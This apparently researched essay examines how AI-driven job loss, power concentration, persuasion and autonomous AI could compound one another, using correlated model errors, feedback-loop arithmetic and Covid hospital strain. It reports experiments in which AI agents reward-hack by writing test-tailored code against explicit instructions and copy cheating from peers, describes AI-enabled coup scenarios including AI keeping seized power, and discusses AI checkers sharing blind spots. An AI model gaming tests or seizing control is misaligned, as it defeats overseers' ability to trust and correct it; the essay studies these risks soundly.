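Competition between AI developers could be a shared cause of several of the four trends. A company that fears falling behind may spend less time testing its agents, which makes incidents with autonomous AI more likely. It may also cut prices, so that other firms automate office work sooner, and spend so much on data centres that smaller rivals give up. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that economic incentives may lead companies to deploy AI in high-stakes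 fields without sufficient safeguards. They describe a plausible mechanism but do not measure it. Better evidence would be, for example, a finding that companies shorten their safety tests when a rival announces a new model, and that the same announcements speed up automation.

Competition can also reduce a risk, since a company with strong rivals has less power over its customers and over governments. A condition that raises one risk and lowers another makes them coincide less often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that competition is fierce half of the time. Harm A then has an 18% chance and harm B a 2% chance, and these figures are reversed when competition is weak. Each harm has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of both is 0.36%, compared with 1% if they were independent. It is therefore unclear whether competition makes the four AI risks more or less likely to coincide, and the answer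 may differ from pair to pair.

Reliance on the same few models is easier to study. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal argument to 2021 work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. If many decision-makers adopt the same scoring system, each may reasonably believe it is the best available, but they will all make the same mistakes. Society can then end up worse off than with less accurate evaluators who err independently.

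Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated this for hiring in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They had 20 language models rate how well real résumés fit real job descriptions, and assumed that every firm interviews the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms chose independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm used a randomly selected language model, about 20% got no interview. Some of these rejections may be correct, because the applicant would be a poor fit by any sensible standard. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that applicants can benefit on average when firms share models, because about as many people get hired and those with offers have more choice.

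Cloud providers are a separate weak point. A bank, a hospital and a ministry might use models from three different developers but run them all in the same company's data centres. An outage would then stop all three. Preventing this requires separate infrastructure, because using different models only protects against shared flaws in judgment. Firms rarely publish the data that would show how many important services depend on the same provider, so the size of this risk remains conjecture.

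### How similar the errors of different models are

Using different models gives more protection if they fail on different tasks. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second dataset with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies.

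Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. Two students who have never met would also agree more than a third of the time. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues more generally that any measure of excessive agreement depends on what the researcher expects from independent models and on which models and questions are compared.

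The results vary a lot between studies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Some correlation is expected, because all forecasters who consider an event unlikely err in the same direction when it happens. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, but an average of 0.90 among a group of other models. Two models' errors can therefore be independent, but a buyer can't assume they are just because the models have different makers.

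Correlations between pairs of harms also don't determine how likely three or more are to happen together. In the example with harms A and B, add a third harm, C, that also has a 10% chance and coincides with each of the others 3.56% of the time. The chance of all three happening together could be anything from 0% to 3.56%. If the shared condition is the only link between them, that chance is 1.48%.

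*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found such a gap in real data. It tested 67 language models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted 2.3%. Chen compares this to the models used for CDOs, which also fitted moderate losses better than extreme ones. But 17 problems is a small sample, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a failure by all 67 models.

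The same issue arises when one AI system checks another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the answer is:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula applies to any two events, including harms A and B, for which ρ is about 0.28. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using simple classifiers that read a model's judgment from its internal activity. Choosing the second model from a different family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

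The formula helps explain why. If two hypothetical checkers each miss 10% of false claims, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both miss the same claim from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving their error rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers that chance to 2.0%. Improving accuracy can therefore prevent more shared misses than reducing correlation, although Kim and colleagues found that the best models also make the most similar errors.

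These figures come from test questions. They make it plausible that one flaw could affect recruitment, medical advice and software security at the same time, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

### Separating spread from a shared tendency

If many AI agents misbehave at once, they may share a tendency to do so, or they may have picked it up from one another. Sienicki and Sienicki note that correlation alone does not show that a failure has spread. The distinction matters because separating the agents would stop the spread but would not fix a flaw they all had from the start.

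*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that can distinguish the two. An agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade code tailored to the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code anyway to pass the faulty test.

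Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's earlier code, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nothing to copy from teammates. Vaid found that the increase came from a shared cause, a sentence that only the teams had received. It told them that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. When lone agents got this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and did not get the sentence.

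Vaid then tested for spread by changing the number of accepted cheats in the record. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model in most of the experiments, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. For the older GPT-4.1, it raised the rate from 9% to 86%. So both explanations were true, and for GPT-5.6 Luna their effects were of similar size, since the sentence had raised cheating from about 6% to 44%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

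In another experiment, agents worked in networks of 256, and each saw the code of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This gap is weaker evidence of spread, because Vaid planted only the first cheater and did not randomly assign which agents later had cheating neighbours. Cheating also depended on the problem, and on a second one all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the record was empty, so cheating can increase even without a cheat to imitate.

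Detecting cheating was not enough to stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheating attempts, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

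Researchers cannot randomly assign job losses to one country and not another. To test whether one of the four AI trends drives another, they would have to look for situations in which one harm increased before the other could have influenced it. For example, if lobbying by AI firms rises in a region where nobody has yet lost work to AI, local job losses cannot be the reason.

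## Chains and feedback loops between jobs, power, persuasion and autonomous AI

Four trends make six pairs, and in each pair either trend could increase the other. Direct measurements of these effects are rare, so most of the evidence comes from similar cases, such as oil states and towns that lost their factories. Its quality differs widely between pairs:

| Pair | Best support for a link |
|---|---|
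| Jobs and power | Statistical studies of oil-rich states |
| Jobs and persuasion | Studies of voting in places that lost work to imports or robots |
| Power and persuasion | One experiment with a covert chatbot, and the history of corporate lobbying |
| Power and autonomous AI | Detailed arguments and scenarios |
| Jobs and autonomous AI | Brief arguments |
| Persuasion and autonomous AI | None |

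### Jobs and power

Governments respond to ordinary people partly because they need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes this dependence from the influence people exercise deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Pay for work has made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century. Governments tax that income, so they benefit from having healthy and educated workers. They also rely on human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. If AI did most of the work, tax revenue would come mainly from AI profits, and governments could automate much of their security forces. Citizens might still be able to vote, but governments would lose less by ignoring them.

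Drago and Laine call this change of incentives the intelligence curse, in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, after the resource curse, the harm that natural resource wealth appears to do to a country's politics and economy. A state that lives off oil revenue does not have to tax its citizens, who then have less reason to demand a say in government and less leverage if they do. Kulveit and colleagues also make the comparison to the resource curse.

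There is fairly strong evidence that oil reduces democracy. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) cites a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) that found this effect by combining 246 estimates from 29 studies. Oil's most consistent effect is to help existing dictatorships survive. No country with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960.

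It is less certain whether taxes explain this. Ross calls the correlations across countries somewhat fragile, perhaps because governments conceal or misreport their oil revenues. In surveys across 15 African countries, people noticed less tax enforcement and demanded less democracy where resource income rose. A field experiment in the Indonesian district of Blora tested the idea more directly. People monitored public officials more closely when the researchers had them experience taxation, but not when they experienced a windfall.

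Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, dispute that oil has any such effect. A corrupt or war-torn country may attract no other industry, which would leave it both dependent on oil and undemocratic without one causing the other. They therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800, and the link disappeared or even reversed. Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reply that oil became harmful only after the 1970s, when many developing countries nationalised their oil industries. When they allowed the effect to differ after 1980, they found it again in Haber and Menaldo's data. Ross is a party to this dispute as well as its reviewer, but the reply explains why the longer time series hides the effect.

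If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of AI wealth on governments depends largely on who collects it. AI profits currently go to private companies, and governments get only a share through taxes. This resembles the oil industry before nationalisation, when foreign firms kept much of the income and oil did little to protect dictators. Ross also describes a study of five former Soviet states in which oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. The analogy suggests that a government is most likely to neglect its citizens if it owns the AI industry or gets most of its revenue from taxing it. Private ownership avoids that problem but leaves power with the companies, and the oil studies do not measure how much influence companies gain.

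The analogy is also weaker for countries that are already democratic. In Ross's review, some studies find that oil stabilises democracies, some find no effect, and some find that it can destroy democracies in poorer countries. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. The political scientist Thad Dunning's explanation is that a small elite that owns most of the wealth may fear that a democratic majority will take it, and oil revenue eases that fear by giving the government something else to distribute. AI revenue could conceivably do the same. Studies of American states and of local politics in Brazil and Argentina also find a milder effect in established democracies, where windfalls help sitting politicians stay in office.

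One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo, a popular pair of examples, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions prevent the curse. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the statistical studies. A more serious problem is that other minerals show no consistent effect on democracy, although they too can fund a government without taxes on citizens. Because nobody knows exactly which property of oil does the damage, we can't tell whether AI shares it.

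The oil studies could understate the danger in one respect, because even the richest oil state needs people to staff its ministries and security forces, and an AI-run state might not. There is decent evidence that rulers who don't need taxpayers stay in power longer. There is much less evidence that an established democracy would decay for this reason, and none yet from a country where AI has replaced most workers.

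### Jobs and persuasion

People who lose their jobs, or whose towns lose jobs, may become more receptive to political messages, especially ones that assign blame. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) uses political instability after mass unemployment as an example of a second-order effect, an unintended consequence of an earlier effect. Chin gives no data for this example, but economists and political scientists have studied the political effects of earlier job losses.

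Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, compared American areas whose industries faced different amounts of competition from Chinese imports. Because imports can also rise when local firms are failing for other reasons, they used China's exports to other rich countries to predict the competition each area faced. Between 2000 and 2016, people in the more exposed areas watched more Fox News, made more polarised campaign donations and moved towards the Republicans in presidential elections. In elections to Congress, exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those where ethnic minorities made up the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats.

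*Global Competition and Brexit* (Colantone and Stanig, 2018) applied a similar method to Britain. It found that in regions where exposure to Chinese imports was one standard deviation higher, the vote to leave the European Union was about 2 percentage points higher. People seem to have reacted to their region's fate as well as their own. *Political Machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) examined industrial robots, which are closer to AI than imports are. It estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 if exposure to robots had not risen in the preceding years. The margin in each state was below one percentage point, so even a small effect could have changed the result.

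These studies make it likely that job losses change votes, but they do not show that persuasion works better on people who have lost their jobs. A laid-off steelworker may vote for tariffs because their interests have changed, without anyone persuading them. The increase in Fox News viewing is more relevant because it shows that people changed where they get their information, but they may have switched channels because their opinions had already changed. Chinese imports and robots also mainly affected factory workers, whereas AI replaces a lot of office work, and accountants might react differently.

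A better test would be to have the same persuasive conversation with people who have recently lost work and with similar people who have not. If those who had lost work changed their views more, that would be an interaction effect in the strict sense. The large persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Velez and colleagues suggest that this test is feasible.

### Power and persuasion

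Whoever runs a chatbot can change what it tells millions of people. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes a less deliberate kind of influence. A government that buys an AI system for its offices also gets the developer's rules about what the system will discuss, recommend or refuse. The developer has then made value choices that elected officials would normally make. If most people consult chatbots with similar training, the range of public opinion could also narrow without anyone planning it.

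The best evidence on deliberate influence is the covert chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which eight weeks of hidden instructions would have moved a vote by about 1 percentage point. If a fifth of voters used such a chatbot and the rest were unaffected, the overall result would move by 0.2 points. That could decide a very close referendum but few others. A company might achieve more by keeping up the effort for years or by choosing which subjects its chatbot avoids, but no experiment has tested either.

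The link between money and opinion is much older than AI. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing lawmakers and public attitudes to smoking. This example shows that economic power can buy persuasion that then protects that power, but not that AI strengthens the link.

AI also makes persuasion cheaper for people with little money. In January 2024, AI-generated calls in the voice of President Biden reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire and told them not to vote in the primary. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use the case to argue that spreading a deception has become much cheaper, while correcting it has not. If small groups can now do what used to take a large campaign budget, AI weakens the advantage of the rich and powerful, even as it makes public debate worse.

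### Power and autonomous AI

Seizing power has always required the help of many people. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, officials have to keep offices running, and any of them might refuse or warn somebody. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI able to do this work would make their cooperation unnecessary.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the need for helpers protects against a coup. Suppose a coup fails if any one of 20 key people refuses, and each has a 90% chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is 0.9 to the power of 20, or 12%. If AI replaces 17 of them and always obeys, the chance rises to 73%. Real conspirators do not decide independently, because a popular leader or fear of punishment may sway all of them at once. The 12% is therefore probably too low, and AI would make less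 difference than these figures suggest.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how this could begin inside an AI company. In its hypothetical scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model before anyone else, and gradually use it for their own ends. Such a company might have the cyberweapons and intelligence analysis of a state without the checks on a democratic one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) focuses more on armies. Once AI systems control a military, someone could take them over through a cyberattack or instructions that insiders had hidden in them. The paper also describes slower routes, in which a company or country uses a temporary lead to obtain a vast number of patents or to shape regulation in its favour.

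All of this is untested argument, because no one has attempted such a coup. It depends on AI being able to replace soldiers and administrators reliably for weeks while people try to stop it, and on the plotters' AI being much better than everyone else's. If the army, the courts and rival companies had comparable systems, they could use them to detect and resist a coup. This risk therefore depends more on the size of a developer's lead over its competitors, and on how many people can use its most capable model unsupervised, than on the model's absolute ability.

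In these coup scenarios, the AI obeys the wrong people, whereas in the incidents that Anthropic and others have reported, an AI system did something nobody had asked for. The two dangers may still be connected, as a comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out. Most people would oppose the plotters, so the plotters couldn't rely on human staff to supervise their AI. They would have to trust it with weapons and infrastructure, and if it had goals of its own, it could keep the power for itself. Concentration of power would then lead to a loss of control over AI. This is plausible, but it requires both a serious coup attempt and an AI that is able and inclined to betray the plotters, and each is unlikely.

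### Autonomous AI, jobs and persuasion

Better models can work alone for longer and so replace more workers. The harms from autonomous AI and from job loss therefore share a cause, but this does not mean that one causes the other. Job losses could lead to harm from autonomous AI if a company dismisses the people who would have noticed an AI agent's mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human supervision to be at a competitive disadvantage, and they doubt that people could follow AI's work anyway, given its speed and scale. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) similarly argue that economic and social pressure leads to rushed deployment, which makes AI with the wrong goals more dangerous.

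Neither work provides data. A firm that loses money through an agent's errors has a reason to rehire supervisors, so the effect may correct itself. This is less likely when the errors harm outsiders, as when an agent breaks into someone else's server. Researchers could study the effect by comparing incident counts in firms that cut their supervisory staff and similar firms that did not.

Links between persuasion and autonomous AI are only conjecture. An AI agent might persuade its operator to give it more access, or AI companions might make people less willing to accept limits on AI. Vaid's experiments on cheating, in which agents copied rule-breaking from one another, do not provide evidence for these links because the agents influenced other agents, not humans.

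### The loop through economy, culture and state

Kulveit and colleagues combine several of these links into a loop. By gradual disempowerment they mean the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. It does not require a coup or an AI with hostile goals. Companies, officials and consumers only have to keep choosing whatever works best for them at the time. In simplified form, the loop has six steps:

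1. Firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, works around the clock and can be copied. A firm that refuses loses business to one that doesn't.
2. Income moves from workers to the owners of AI. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, but as households earn a smaller share, firms have less reason to produce what they want.
3. AI firms use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.
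4. AI produces more of the news, entertainment and conversation that form people's opinions. Ideas that harmed the people who held them used to die out when their communities failed. Ideas that AI systems can spread by themselves no longer depend on human communities.
5. The state relies less on citizens' taxes and work, and gets better at predicting and preventing protests. Ignoring the public becomes cheaper.
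6. With weaker opposition from voters and the state, firms replace more workers, and the loop starts again.

The loop also contains smaller loops. For example, if students expect AI to take over translation, fewer of them learn languages. Employers then find fewer good translators and buy AI sooner, which confirms the expectation. This smaller loop can begin before AI is better than the people it replaces.

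People might not notice the larger loop for a long time, because they could get richer while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and compare it to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose art is flourishing while they have little say in the states around them. In the more extreme version, AI firms outbid humans for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Whether the loss of influence would be permanent depends on more assumptions than the loop itself does.

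The obvious objection is that the economy, culture and state keep one another in check. States regulate markets, and public opinion disciplines states. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these connections can work in either direction. A state that can restrain a company can also protect it from its critics. Using one of the three systems to repair another then makes people more dependent on the system that does the repairing:

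| Attempted repair | New problem |
|---|---|
| The state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income | Citizens depend on the state, while the state no longer depends on their taxes |
| The state regulates AI-made news and entertainment | The government decides what people may hear |
| Citizens get more direct control over the state | AI-influenced opinion has a more direct effect on laws |
| One country restricts AI by itself | Countries without restrictions overtake it economically |

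Each of these side effects is plausible, but listing them does not show that they cancel out the benefit. Pensioners in many countries already live largely on state payments, and parties compete hard for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners are safe because the rest of the population still works and expects to retire. But the example still shows that people who depend on the state don't automatically lose political influence. Kulveit and colleagues are also open to such measures. They recommend taxing AI revenue to support human participation, making democratic procedures faster and more representative, and limiting what AI may own or decide. They consider these limits mostly temporary solutions, because the incentive to evade a rule grows with the profit it prevents. They know of no complete plan.

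Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the more basic criticism that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that reinforces the risk, and describe a society that slides into disaster without meaningful opposition. But people interpret what is happening to them and organise. Strikes, boycotts, new parties and court cases could slow or reverse automation, and historians of technology have repeatedly found such resistance. Jedlička argues that the mere expectation of powerful AI could cause severe social conflict before the technology arrives. Feedback that slows AI can therefore also cause harm.

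This somewhat overstates the omission, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protests, democratic control and checks between institutions, and argue that AI will weaken all of them. But they give much more space to the forces that drive the loop than to those that slow it, and they don't compare the two. Neither does Jedlička, who offers historical analogies mainly as illustrations. The disagreement is about which forces are stronger, and verbal argument alone cannot settle that.

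### How much a loop amplifies the first change

A loop can be harmless or explosive, depending on its gain. The gain, g, is the fraction of a change that comes back after one trip around the loop. Suppose AI replaces 1,000 workers in a region, and the political consequences later lead to the replacement of another 500. The gain is 0.5. If it stays the same, those 500 lead to 250 more, then 125, and so on. The first change is multiplied by:

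1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

The equation holds for gains between −1 and 1. A negative gain means that the loop dampens the change, for instance because job losses provoke a law that saves other jobs. All figures here are illustrations:

| Gain | Multiplier | Jobs lost in the end, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 667 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1,250 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10,000 |
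| 1 or more | No limit | All jobs that AI can do |

If the gain is 1 or more, every round is at least as large as the one before, so the total grows until something outside the formula stops it, such as running out of jobs to automate. Just below 1, small differences in the gain have large effects. Raising the gain from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the final loss from 10,000 jobs to 20,000.

A loop's gain is the product of its links' gains. Suppose that a 10% increase in automation raises the political influence of AI firms by 8%, that a 10% increase in influence weakens labour protection by 5%, and that a 10% weakening of protection raises automation by 5%. Then g is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the loop adds only a quarter to the original change, even though each link sounds alarming by itself.

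Long loops are especially likely to be weak. If each of the six steps in the loop through economy, culture and state had a gain of 0.8, the total gain would be about 0.26 and the multiplier about 1.4. But a single link can have a gain above 1, so a long loop is not necessarily safe. Because the gains multiply, halving the gain of any one link halves the gain of the whole loop, so a government doesn't have to fix every link. If g was 0.9, the multiplier would fall from 10 to 1.8. This is a reason for more optimism than Kulveit and colleagues express, provided the repair does not strengthen another link.

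If two loops start from automation, one running through the state and the other through culture, and share no other step, their gains add up. With gains of 0.6 and 0.5, the first loop alone would multiply job losses by 2.5 and the second alone would double them. A region might be able to cope with either. Together, the loops have a gain of 1.1, and job losses grow without limit in the model. If organised resistance of the kind Jedlička describes adds a gain of −0.3, the total falls to 0.8 and the multiplier to 5, so the losses are still serious but finite. An analyst who studies one loop at a time would miss both the unlimited growth and the effect of resistance in preventing it.

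Nobody has measured g for any of these loops. Kulveit and colleagues say researchers still have to develop early warning signs of dangerous feedback. They suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of popular content that AI produces, the complexity of laws and the use of AI in lobbying. These figures would show how far each trend has gone, but measuring a gain also requires knowing how much one trend changes another. The import studies come closest to this for job losses and voting, but they do not follow the effect from votes to laws and back to employment.

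A measured link may also change over time. In a simple economic model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first phase of automation, then collapse before AI can do everything. A researcher who measured the link between automation and workers' bargaining power in the first phase could conclude that automation strengthens workers.

It would also be hard to tell a limited loop from an unlimited one using early data. Suppose one trip around the loop takes four years, about as long as a term of parliament. After one trip, an initial loss of 1,000 jobs has grown to 1,900 if the gain is 0.9, and to 2,100 if it is 1.1. Ordinary fluctuations in employment could easily hide that difference, although the losses would eventually level off at 10,000 in the first case and keep growing in the second. With a gain of 0.9, it would take 24 years for even half of the final losses to appear.

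## How some harms weaken the capacity to deal with others

A harm that uses up response capacity can worsen every problem that depends on the same money, staff or trust, whereas a link between two trends affects only those two. If the region from the earlier examples spends its reserves on unemployment benefits, it has less left for AI incidents and for problems unrelated to AI, such as the next flood.

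*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) bases its case for dangerous interactions mainly on how some harms weaken the capacity to deal with others. It also mentions a few links between pairs of harms, such as cyberattacks that make it harder to keep knowledge about weapons secret.

This mechanism operates only when problems compete for the same scarce resource. Nurses can't audit AI models, so crowded hospitals weaken AI regulation only indirectly, by taking up budgets and ministers' time. A society with spare capacity can lose some of it before any problem gets worse.

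### How a small shortfall can grow

Suppose a society has 10 units of capacity a year and faces three problems that need 4 units each. It can handle any two of them, but all three need 12 units, so 2 go unmet. A constant shortfall of 2 might be tolerable, but neglected problems often do further damage, as when overworked staff resign. If each unmet unit removes half a unit of the next year's capacity, capacity falls to 9 in the second year. The shortfall is then 3, so capacity falls by another 1.5 units in the third year, and the shortfall keeps growing.

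Society can also add capacity, for example by hiring and training people. The table shows what happens if it adds 1.5 units a year, depending on when it starts:

| Year | No additions | Additions start at once | Additions start a year late | Additions start two years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 10.5 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 11.25 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 12.4 (gap closed) | 9 | 6.75 |
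| 5 | 1.9 | Gap closed | 9 | 5.6 |

Depending on when it starts, the same yearly effort can close the gap, hold it steady or only slow its growth. If u is this year's shortfall and a is the yearly addition, next year's shortfall is 1.5u − a, so it shrinks only if a is more than half of u. Adding more than 1 unit is enough in the first year, but if nothing is added until two years later, it takes more than 2.25 units.

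If society adds no capacity, by the third year it has only 7.5 units, which is too little to handle even two of the problems, because together they need 8. Solving one problem completely would have stopped the decline in the second year, but it is no longer enough in the third.

Real declines are probably less abrupt than in the model, which does not include governments borrowing, asking for help or giving up on less important goals. It also leaves out the capacity used up in adding more, since experienced staff have to train new staff.

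### Four ways AI could reduce capacity

According to Bales, harms from AI could damage the social contract, exhaust institutions, leave elites with little reason to act, and degrade the information people rely on.

The social contract is people's acceptance of their institutions in return for security and a fair share of prosperity. Bales takes this part of his argument from Peter Turchin, who applies mathematical models to history, and from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. When inequality rises, more people try to join the elite, to escape relative poverty and to share the elite's power. Many fail, and some of them turn against the system, with support from a population that also feels left behind. The unrest can escalate to coup attempts, and it leaves the state less able to handle other problems. AI might speed this up if it takes office jobs from graduates who expected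 good careers, but that is conjecture.

Turchin predicted in 2010 that the United States would become more unstable by about 2020, and his supporters count the unrest that year as a success. But one correct forecast is weak evidence. His critics object that historical data are too patchy for such models, and that almost any crisis involves some disappointed members of the elite. Comparisons between countries don't settle the dispute either. Alesina and Perotti found in 1996, in a sample of 71 countries, that inequality increases instability, but Posner argued in 1997 that average income matters more than its distribution. If Posner is right, AI that makes nearly everyone richer would do little damage to stability, even if it made a few people enormously rich. The studies of imports and robots show that job losses change votes, but not that they leave a state unable to function.

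Institutions can also run out of staff and attention. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local offices with requests for public records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from election work to finding documents. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use this case, which required no AI, to explain how AI could overload agencies. Agencies often have a legal duty to process every comment, appeal or complaint, and the effort of writing one used to limit how many they received. AI removes most of that effort. An overloaded agency may then demand complicated forms or charge for faster handling, which keeps out ordinary citizens along with the spam.

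Wealthy people may lose interest in a problem they can pay to avoid. If an AI failure shuts down a public hospital, they can go to a private one. The Cape Town households that installed their own water supplies fit this pattern. But private facilities can serve as a public reserve in an emergency. In spring 2020, England's National Health Service used private hospitals, cancelled planned operations and brought back former staff. Without such measures, it would not have had enough capacity for all its patients, according to *Adapting hospital capacity to meet changing demands during the COVID-19 pandemic*.

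Bad information makes other harms harder to deal with when people cannot agree on what the problem is or don't believe those who offer a solution. Covid-19 vaccination rates in Britain were lower in poorer areas and in some ethnic minority communities. Hallett, who chairs the public inquiry into Britain's handling of the pandemic, blames false information online and a lack of trust in authority in *Module 4 Chair's Statement*. Distrust weakened the response but didn't stop it, since almost 87% of adults in England had received at least one dose by July 2021.

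A false message can also use up the capacity to deal with other harms, even when hardly anyone believes it. In March 2022, a crude fake video showed Ukraine's president calling for surrender. It was soon exposed, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that the government had to spend time refuting it in the first weeks of Russia's invasion. Producing such a video takes far less effort than tracing its source and reaching everyone who saw it.

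Bales deliberately concentrates on scenarios that go badly. He mentions that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other harms too. His argument therefore makes it plausible that AI could reduce the capacity to deal with other harms, but leaves open whether it would do so on balance.

### Covid-19 and British hospitals

The pandemic is a useful test of the mechanism, because a single disease took staff and beds away from the treatment of all others. In February 2020, the NHS in England had 4,122 adult intensive care beds, and patients occupied 80% of them. In January 2021, patients occupied 5,702. Gavi's *COVID*, an article by the doctors Charlotte Summers, Kevin Fong and Tim Cook, explains that hospitals could set up beds almost overnight, but specialist staff take years to train. A patient on a ventilator normally has one intensive care nurse. In 2020,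 national guidance let one nurse look after up to six. Hospitals also moved staff from operating theatres and wards to intensive care, which the three doctors consider the main cause of the backlog in planned treatment.

A hospital bed adds no capacity without trained staff and equipment, as *Why hospital capacity is more complex than bed capacity* (Abbasi, 2024) explains, drawing on an analysis by Fong and colleagues. The emergency hospital in London's ExCeL exhibition centre supplied extra beds very quickly, but they went unused. Some critics wrongly concluded from empty beds that the NHS had exaggerated the pressure.

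National figures also did not show local shortages. Between December 2020 and February 2021, hospitals transferred 2,151 critically ill patients for lack of capacity, compared with 68 in the same months a year earlier. Specialist staff had to accompany each patient, so every transfer temporarily worsened the shortage at the original hospital.

The pandemic also harmed people who didn't have Covid. In 2020, planned operations in England and Wales fell by 38.6% and emergency operations by 13.4%, according to *Optimizing Surgical Care Amidst COVID-19*. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report* describes people waiting for a new hip who deteriorated so much that surgery was no longer an option. *Adapting hospital capacity* estimates that England could do all its planned surgery as long as Covid patients occupied no more than 1,550 intensive care beds and the other emergency measures stayed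 in place. Above that number, Covid patients and people awaiting planned surgery competed for the same staff and beds.

Fetzer and Rauh (2022), in *Pandemic Pressures and Public Health Care*, come close to measuring the interaction effect. They estimate that between March 2020 and February 2021, 4,003 hospital patients without Covid died because the pandemic had disrupted their care. That is at least one such death for every 30 Covid deaths, though a later version of the paper puts it at one for every 42. The measured harm from displaced care was therefore far smaller than the direct harm from the disease. The count leaves out people who never reached a hospital, so the full effect was probably larger. At least 32,189 people who would normally have started cancer treatment did not, and some of them may have died years later.

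Hallett summarised the healthcare systems' performance as "we coped, but only just", and her inquiry credits extraordinary efforts by staff with preventing a much worse outcome. It also found that the systems were overstretched and understaffed before the pandemic, so they had little spare capacity to lose.

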